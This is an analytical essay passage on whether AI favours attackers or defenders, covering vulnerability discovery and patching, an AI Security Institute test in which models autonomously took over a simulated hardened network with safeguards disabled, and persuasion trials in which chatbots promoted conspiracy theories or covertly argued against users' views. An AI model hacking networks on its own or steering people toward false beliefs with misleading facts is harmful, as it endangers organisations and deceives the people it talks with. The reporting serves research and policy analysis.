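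Human work is the limiting factor at almost every stage. Outside security firms check each possible flaw, and they had reviewed only 6,376 by November, of which 94% were real. Somebody then has to write a report, and a maintainer has to design a repair that doesn't break anything else. In a progress report in May, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, according to the same report, but maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 reported to them. The average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it would not yet include the slowest repairs.

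Bruce Schneier found these figures odd. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomed the discoveries but complained that maintainers had patched almost none of them and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic answers that publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, so it instead publishes coded fingerprints of its findings, which outsiders can later use to check that it had them.

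The security company VulnCheck has been keeping its own count and is much less impressed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers are known to have used two of them. VulnCheck also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a narrower measure than the 629 in the company's own total. (Both companies sell security products, so neither is a neutral judge.)

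Attacks on only two of the 442 flaws are good news for defenders but weak evidence about who is ahead, because a defender found these flaws and, in many cases, had them repaired before publishing. The count excludes any flaws that attackers found with similar tools and kept secret. VulnCheck's count of duplicates may be better evidence. The number of Anthropic's findings that duplicated someone else's rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps defenders, but it also means that a flaw on a waiting list probably won't stay secret.

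Anthropic has tried to relieve the shortage of human reviewers by sending more findings straight to maintainers, who then have to check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by November. They judged that 19 were not security flaws and rated the other six low in severity. Money may help more, and TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security in August, partly to pay for patching and for designs that rule out whole classes of attack.

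### Where repairs keep up

Companies that own their code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's May report. Mozilla controls the code, employs people to repair it and can update users' browsers automatically, so it can protect millions of people fairly soon after finding a flaw.

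The pattern is similar at other firms. Businesses using a tool built on a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a figure for Anthropic's own systems that is nearly thirty times the 629 fixes in open-source projects, though an "issue" in a company's internal systems may be much less serious than a flaw in a program used across the internet.

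Large organisations are finding more serious software flaws, according to public records. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked the serious flaws published by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The June 2026 total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Some of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws, but a published flaw usually comes with a fix, so these organisations seem to be clearing a backlog of flaws that attackers could otherwise have used.

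AI can also help defenders notice an attack in progress. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, argues that AI detects better than it deceives. If so, it should favour defenders, because an intruder usually has to pass for a legitimate user, and a defender's AI can compare each action with normal activity on the network. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single success chosen by the model's seller, so it only illustrates Maschmeyer's argument. If the argument is right, it would explain why defenders could keep an advantage even if software always had some flaws.

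### The December test and the defender's handicap

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its most worrying result so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They did so in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was offering to defenders in August, never took it over. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat a much easier network, which was small and weakly defended.

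In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate on this network were below 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would be less than 5%. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, which almost any criminal could afford.

The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was monitoring the network or trying to remove them. The test therefore left out the kind of defence on which Maschmeyer's argument depends. A large bank has staff who look for intruders day and night, so the result is weak evidence of how an attack there would end. Many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks, so that part of the simulation was fairly realistic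 for them.

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which says that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

In September the centre had published a more general reason to doubt that equal tools produce equal results. Dave Chismon's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." An attacker mainly needs a flaw and a way to avoid detection, and an AI system can work on both. A defender may need a manager to approve a shutdown, a supplier to change a contract,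 or a finance department to pay for a new server. If AI makes technical work ten times as fast but leaves those decisions as slow as before, attackers gain more from it. Chismon still thinks defenders can do much more with AI than they do now.

This agrees with Schneier's older story of the bank robber who gets a car before the police do. It also suggests a limit to the case for speed, because hospital boards don't meet more often when models get faster.

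### The race to install repairs

A security patch protects people only once they install it. Until then, publishing it can put them in more danger, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program and see what the maintainers changed. Turning that information into an attack used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did it without help, and that one difficult case took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

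Attackers were already getting faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that in 2018 and 2019 attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw after its patch was released, and that by 2023 they took five. Its *M-Trends 2026* report gives an average for 2025 of about minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically began before the patch was released. Google's researchers counted 75 zero-days exploited in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Defenders were much slower. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* studied flaws in devices that connect company networks to the internet, and found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of them over the year, taking a median of 32 days. These figures all predate Mythos Preview, so they are a baseline for judging its effects.

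Faster attacks and more flaws harm different defenders. Suppose software makers release ten serious patches a month and attackers need five days to exploit the flaw each one fixes. A firm that installs each patch in five days is never exposed to these attacks. A hospital that takes 60 days is exposed for 55 days per patch, or 550 days in total for each month's patches. Now suppose attackers need only one day and makers release 35 patches a month, roughly in line with Epoch AI's figures. The firm's total rises from zero to 140 days, and the hospital's from 550 to 2,065.

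The firm can get back to zero days of exposure by installing patches within a day. The hospital would be nearly as exposed even if attackers had not sped up, with a total of 1,925 days. Most of its extra exposure comes from the number of patches, which is rising because defenders elsewhere are finding more flaws. In this example, the discoveries that make Firefox safer also make the hospital less safe until it can keep up with the patches.

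Updating software quickly also carries risks. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its own security software. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and it disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals, although no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Accidents like this are why large organisations prefer to test updates before installing them, which makes it hard for them to patch within a day.

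Software companies traditionally give a maintainer 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Anthropic plans to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaw within weeks, since secrecy would then protect nobody for long, but it could do harm if overworked volunteers miss it and the details are published before a patch is ready.

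### Signs of a new equilibrium

The number of flaws found is a poor guide to whether the equilibrium is arriving, because it rises both when defenders search harder and when programmers write worse code. Better evidence would be a stronger model searching the same program and finding fewer serious flaws than the previous model did. Firefox would be a good program to check, but the stronger model found more flaws for version 150 than the previous one had for version 148, so in April Firefox was not close to running out of findable flaws.

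For open-source software, the clearest sign of an equilibrium that favours defenders would be a shrinking list of reported but unfixed flaws. The list was still growing in November. Maintainers would have to fix about seven times as many flaws a day as they did over the summer just to keep up with Anthropic's recent rate of reporting, and others send them reports too.

Attack figures are harder to interpret. A fall in the number of zero-days attackers use, from 90 in 2025 to fewer in 2027, would be encouraging, but researchers can count only the attacks that somebody notices. Better detection could raise the count even while defenders were winning. Losses from break-ins and the share of attempted attacks that succeed would be better measures if organisations reported them consistently. Repeating the Zero Energy test with an AI defender on the network would also help settle how far Maschmeyer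 is right.

Large firms with their own programmers could plausibly reach a better equilibrium within a few years. They have the strongest models, they are repairing many flaws, and they can check new code before it ships. Volunteers who maintain open-source programs could follow if somebody pays for the human work. The large firms have a selfish reason to pay, because their own products include those programs.

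The outlook is much worse for hospitals, councils and small businesses. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed to long-standing weaknesses. Some of the remedies are old and fairly cheap. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes AI-driven attacks as a faster way to exploit weaknesses that defenders already know about. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full logs.

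Old equipment is the hardest to protect. Carlini and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance how they will handle a serious flaw in a program that nobody supports any longer. A hospital may own a working scanner whose software maker stopped updating it years ago. No patch will arrive, however good the models become, so the hospital has to disconnect the scanner from the network or replace it.

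## Controlled experiments on whom AI helps

The effect of AI on the record of software security since April is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who gets a tool. The groups are then alike on average, so a large difference between them afterwards is probably due to the tool. Several such experiments test whether AI is as useful for harm as for good, which bears on step (b) of the accelerationist argument, that good actors will hold the advantage.

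### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many people worry that AI could help someone with no training make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a safe stand-in for this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had hardly any laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the novices worked alone on five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet. Of the 153, 77 were chosen at random to also have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

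AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, so the models helped novices much less than expected.

The secondary results look a little better for AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was clearly more than chance. The largest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

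So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lost some confidence in it, while the people without it became surer that it would have helped them. One likely reason AI disappointed its users is that beginners, unlike trained researchers, can't tell when its advice is wrong. Hong and colleagues cite recent cases in which AI sped up trained researchers' work. This might favour good actors, since most trained biologists are trying to cure diseases. But a trained person who meant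 harm would get the same help, and the trial included nobody with that training.

Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They didn't test whether the same models help people develop vaccines or detect outbreaks, so the trial can't show which side gains more. A forecast of engineered pandemics would also need an estimate of how many people would try to cause one.

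### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI can lead people toward the truth comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's reasons for about eight minutes. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated.

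On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another, or about 20% of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who had argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not faded when Costello and colleagues contacted participants again after ten days and two months. This was surprising because many psychologists thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence could hardly change them.

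In 2026 the journal Science published a warning about the study, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, because the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The finding still looks sound. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and still found a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

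Most of the AI's persuasive effect seems to come from evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) compares several versions of the conversation. Telling the AI to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies without detectably changing its effect on belief. The effect weakened sharply only when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument. If people respond to evidence, and there is more good evidence for true claims than for false ones, then using AI to make arguments easier to produce should favour the truth in the long run.

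### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested that hope on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Choosing theories they were unsure about made the comparison fair, because their belief had equal room to rise or fall. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

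| Model | Rise when the AI argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, AI was about as good at spreading these beliefs as at reducing them. OpenAI's normal safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference. Instructing the model to use only true claims cut the increase in belief by roughly two thirds and left the decrease about the same. In some of these conversations, the model was supposed to defend the theory but began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Even when it kept defending the theory, it raised belief somewhat by choosing true but misleading facts and leaving out the context.

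Unlike the other four models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote. It followed the instruction in only 21% of conversations, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A company can therefore build a model that favours the truth, but nothing forces it to do so, and a propagandist who writes the instructions will not ask for true claims only.

Truth had the advantage in other respects. Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory. In the experiment with the unguarded model, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, and 7% when it argued in favour. When the researchers then admitted the deception and had a second AI rebut the false claims, belief dropped to about six points below where it had started. But few people who encounter a lie online get a correction like this one, which came immediately and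 answered each false claim.

The most encouraging result came from the last experiment, in which Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. The proportion willing to post in the theory's favour fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by only about nine points after Claude or Grok argued for it, and that rise could have been chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs would spread more slowly than true ones, even with equally persuasive AI on both sides.

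### Persuasion and accuracy

Most political arguments concern claims that are less plainly false than a typical conspiracy theory. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. It also worked better than telling the model to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point.

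The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations Hackenburg and colleagues identified, compared with 16% on average.

This does not show that lying makes a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conversations, the number of claims mattered, but the number of false ones made no detectable difference once the total was taken into account. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* offers the simple explanation that anyone who needs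 a huge number of facts will run out of good ones and start using worse ones.

These results can be reconciled with those on conspiracy theories. Persuaders lose little by being honest about an ordinary political question, because plenty of facts support either side. But a rule against lying makes it much harder to persuade people of a false theory, which has few facts to support it. So truth has little advantage unless something makes persuaders stick to it.

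Instructing a chatbot to be truthful can fail. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in December 2025, chatbots promoted candidates in several countries. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, even when explicitly told to be truthful. They suggest that this happened because of imbalances in what the models "know".

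A few large companies also can't control who has a persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and had a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised its effect from about six points to nine, about the same as a much larger commercial model. Skilled persuasion also used to be scarce. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, AI moved it by 8.2 points more than they did, and AI also beat the experts. Small charities and small extremist groups can now both afford a more persuasive advocate than any person they could have hired.

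### Helping divided groups agree

The same technique can serve a friendlier purpose in the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the system in 2024. Members first write down their opinions. One language model then drafts group statements, and another predicts how far the members will endorse each one. The members rank the drafts and criticise the top-ranked one, and the system then revises it, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes.

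A large British study compared statements written by an AI with statements written by human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, which also took in dissenting views instead of simply siding with the majority. That is a real but modest lead over an even split, and preferring one draft to another is far from settling a dispute. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up, explains that "common ground" here means statements people accept for the sake of the conversation but may not deeply believe. It suggests that the system could also help by clarifying what the group still disagrees about before a vote or a negotiation.

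The scholar Volpe argues that Habermas never thought debate should aim at consensus, and that a machine built to produce it may get in the way of people speaking for themselves. The participants never talk to each other directly. They still have to read, write and come back for another round, so human attention limits how far the method can spread, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out.

The Habermas Machine and Hackenburg's persuasive chatbot both generate several drafts and use a second model to choose one. In the Habermas Machine, that model predicts which statement a group will endorse, while in the chatbot it predicts which reply is most likely to change a person's mind. Whoever runs the system chooses between these aims, and could present a statement chosen to persuade people as one chosen for the group's endorsement.

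### When everyone has the tool

Each of these trials measures what one person gains from one tool at one time, while everyone else carries on as before. The results are a poor guide to an equilibrium, in which opponents also have the tool and people are used to it. The UK AI Security Institute's test on a simulated company network had a similar limitation, because nobody was defending the network.

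Suppose a candidate's chatbot wins the support of 4% of the voters who talk to it. If only one candidate has a chatbot and it reaches half the electorate, that candidate gains two percentage points. If both have one and each reaches half, the gains roughly cancel and both candidates have wasted their money. If one reaches 60% of voters and the other 40%, the first gains a net 0.8 points. The effect measured in a trial would be 4% in all three cases.

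Reaching people is difficult. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, a single open argument with people whose chatbot had stayed neutral moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

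Four in ten people given the covert chatbot never encountered its argument, and those who did hardly changed their minds. They also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would presumably lose more customers. These results are reassuring about secret manipulation, though the researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained. They are less encouraging for people who hope to use AI against conspiracy theories, because participants in the conspiracy theory experiments had agreed to a conversation that most believers may never start.

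*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that a chatbot persuades less when people know that it is trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* detected no such drop when the AI was arguing against a conspiracy theory. If both results hold up, disclosing the aim to persuade reduces the influence of honest persuaders less than that of others, which would be an advantage for truth. But the topics differed, and the conspiracy experiment was too imprecise to rule out a drop of about six points, more than half of the usual effect.

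Experience with AI does not reliably teach people when to trust it. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed a series of puzzles with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each puzzle, people followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without the answers, they followed the always-wrong AI 48% of the time and the always-right AI 38% of the time.

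So people do adapt, but only if they find out soon enough that the advice was bad. A programmer usually learns within minutes that code doesn't run, but a voter may never find out that a chatbot made up a statistic.

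## Forecasts of harm and the case for faster science

The biology trial showed that the AI of mid-2025 gave novices little help. But whether to speed up science depends partly on forecasts of weapons that nobody has made yet. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) compares the gains in income and health from science with forecasts of deaths from engineered viruses. He finds that the benefits are much larger, unless such a virus could end civilisation. If it could, the answer depends on whose forecasts are right and how much the distant future is worth. His results bear on steps (c) and (d) of the accelerationist argument, that the damage along the way will be bearable and that speed helps.

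### What a year of science is worth

Clancy values a year of science by comparing the normal world with one that stops doing science for a year and then carries on as before. Once the pause had taken full effect, incomes would be about 0.25% lower in every later year. Improvements in health would also run about seven months behind, because he attributes 56% of the rise in life expectancy to science.

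The benefits of science arrive slowly. He assumes a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in the richest countries, and that the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus, by contrast, could spread everywhere in weeks. He also assumes that small groups will be able to make such viruses from about 2038, and that an extra year of science brings this date forward by a year.

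In a simplified version, a parent cares about a child, born just as the danger begins, and a grandchild. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each dangerous year. An extra year of danger costs 2d lifetimes, because if the child dies the grandchild will never be born. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit, gaining about 0.125% of a lifetime's welfare from higher income and 0.261% from better health. The extra year of science is worth having if

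2d < 0.125% + 0.261%,

so d has to be below about 0.19% a year.

The full model adds up the welfare of everyone alive in every future year. It assumes a 2% chance each year that something, such as advanced AI, changes the world so much that past trends no longer help predict the future. A benefit 74 years away therefore counts for about 22% of its full value. By this measure, science is worth having if the new danger kills less than about 0.15% of people a year, or 0.13% in a version with more realistic assumptions about health. At today's population, 0.15% is about 12 million deaths a year, somewhat more than the pandemic caused in 2021.

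Clancy compares the return on science with that of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred version of the calculation, a dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good (he rounds this down to 60 in his closing discussion). A simpler version gives more than 300 times, mainly because it allows better health to raise population growth permanently. The timing of the danger has little effect on these returns. Under the more pessimistic forecasts, the simpler version's return falls only from 239 to 227 if the danger begins next year instead of in 15 years.

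### Two groups of forecasters

Those forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The others were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biosecurity. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group and then with the other group, and could revise them at each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions whose answers would soon be known, and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

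Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument between superforecasters and specialists did not materially change either group's views, and that the specialists stayed more pessimistic. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, while the median specialist gave about 10%.

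Clancy turned these answers into yearly risks, using a follow-up survey on how deadly the worst pandemics would be. The table shows the results in his preferred version of the model. The returns in the second row leave out extinction.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on a dollar of science | 68 | 48 |
| Chance of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
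| Value of the future above which faster science does harm, in years of present welfare | about 19,000 | about 95 |

The specialists' estimate is about 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and about 140 times for extinction. The two groups' original answers for 2100 differed only by a factor of 2.5, so much of the gap comes from the follow-up survey and the assumptions used to fit the answers into one model. Only 14 biosecurity specialists took part, too few for much confidence in the exact ratio. However, both groups' estimates of added deaths are far below the 0.15% threshold, so the case for faster science holds easily as long as civilisation is safe.

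### If civilisation could end

An extra year of danger also adds to the risk that humanity loses its whole future. Clancy's figures imply that a year of science is worth between 8 and 11 days of present welfare for everyone alive. On the specialists' forecasts, the extra year of danger carries a 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction. If the future is worth 95 years of present welfare, the expected loss is about 8 days, which cancels the gain. If the specialists are right, anyone who values the future at more than about a century of present welfare should therefore oppose faster science. In the simpler version of the model, the threshold is about 470 years.

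The case for faster science depends heavily on how the danger ends. In the main model, the danger lasts until something transforms the world, and science doesn't affect when that happens. Faster science therefore makes the danger start earlier without making it end any sooner. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, progress also brings the end forward. Clancy thinks this could happen with viruses too, since researchers have moved quickly in past emergencies. For example, about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about Covid. Scientists may also have already made the discoveries a terrorist would need, in which case pausing science would deprive people of its benefits without protecting them.

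He combines these doubts in a rough calculation. He gives the specialists a 25% chance of being right. If they are right, he sees a 50% chance that the danger still depends on new discoveries and a 50% chance that faster science cannot shorten the danger. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

A 94% chance of being right doesn't settle the question, as Clancy says, because the loss in the other 6% of cases might be enormous. He doesn't take the calculation further because he distrusts models so far from historical experience, but a rough estimate is possible. If the ordinary gain is the same in every case, a 1 in 16 chance of a loss cancels it once the loss is 16 times as large. On the specialists' figures, the loss is that large if the future is worth about 1,500 years of present welfare, and plenty of people would value it more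 highly. This estimate leaves out the cases in which faster science makes extinction less likely, and including them could make faster science worthwhile again.

He advises pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with more weight on the first. That is sensible if the two can be separated, but it doesn't help a funder decide whether to award a grant that would advance both medicine and bioweapons.

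### How the forecasts have turned out

Clancy gives three reasons for trusting the superforecasters more. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to expect less danger. Those who worried most about AI also gave higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests that some people are generally pessimistic. In an older study, experts' forecasts implied between one and five biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, and apparently one occurred.

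By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change. Many of the questions were about rare or slow-moving events, which favours that rule.

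Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

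These results weaken the case for giving superforecasters three-to-one odds. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about extinction, so the record gives no reason to trust either side more on extinction, which matters most here. The superforecasters' worst mistakes were also about AI, which Clancy expects to make biological weapons easier to build.

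The superforecasters did best on the biology trial, however. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would finish the core tasks with AI. The median virologist predicted 40% and the median superforecaster 16%, but only 5% finished. On both occasions, then, the superforecasters expected less from AI than specialists did. They were wrong about AI's performance in an examination but more accurate about what beginners could do with it in a laboratory. The laboratory result counts in their favour because an engineered pandemic would require that kind of work, but the trial tested only one generation of models.

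### Newer surveys

Experts have continued to underestimate AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected this to happen only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025.

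Taken literally, the experts' own answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. But in a survey that began months later, the people who predicted the biology trial still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar question about 2028. They lowered it to 0.2% when they learned how little AI had helped. Perhaps they doubted that a written test is good evidence of laboratory skill, or perhaps forecasts about hypothetical capabilities aren't very reliable.

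Clancy's result about ordinary deaths holds with either figure. If the chance of an epidemic is 1.5% a year, the average epidemic would have to kill 800 million people to produce 12 million expected deaths a year.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Within a year, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these problems, as Live Science reported in September 2026.

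The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed its panel in May and June 2026 about two possible worlds: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a fast one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert forecast a 2% chance in the slow world, and a 10% chance in the fast one, that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because governments and society have less time to adapt.

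This is evidence against step (d), at least for AI. If speed only brought the same dangers forward, the two figures for 2100 should be fairly close, since the slow world would have had another 70 years to catch up. But slow progress up to 2030 might be a sign that very powerful AI is hard to build, in which case the slow world is safer for a reason that policy couldn't reproduce. The survey also left out the benefits of AI, which the panel was due to consider next.

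Experts also expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 in the fast world, compared with $46 billion in the slow one and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Those who forecast high losses thought AI gives attackers the advantage. Anthropic's prediction of an equilibrium that favours defenders could still come true after 2031, but these experts expect large losses during the transition.

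### How much the far future counts

Clancy's threshold of 95 years is equivalent to discounting future welfare by about 1.4% a year, which makes welfare a century from now count for about a quarter as much as welfare today. At any lower rate, the expected harm from faster science exceeds the expected benefit under the specialists' forecasts. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the rate would have to be as low as 0.05% for this to happen. For someone who doesn't discount at all, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that people will settle the galaxy and live there for billions of years would outweigh everything else in the calculation, and could lead to the same conclusion against faster science.

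In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues that nobody can credibly claim to know what delaying AI would do over billions of years, when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty. He would therefore judge AI by its effects on people alive now, and faster medical progress might save many of them. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

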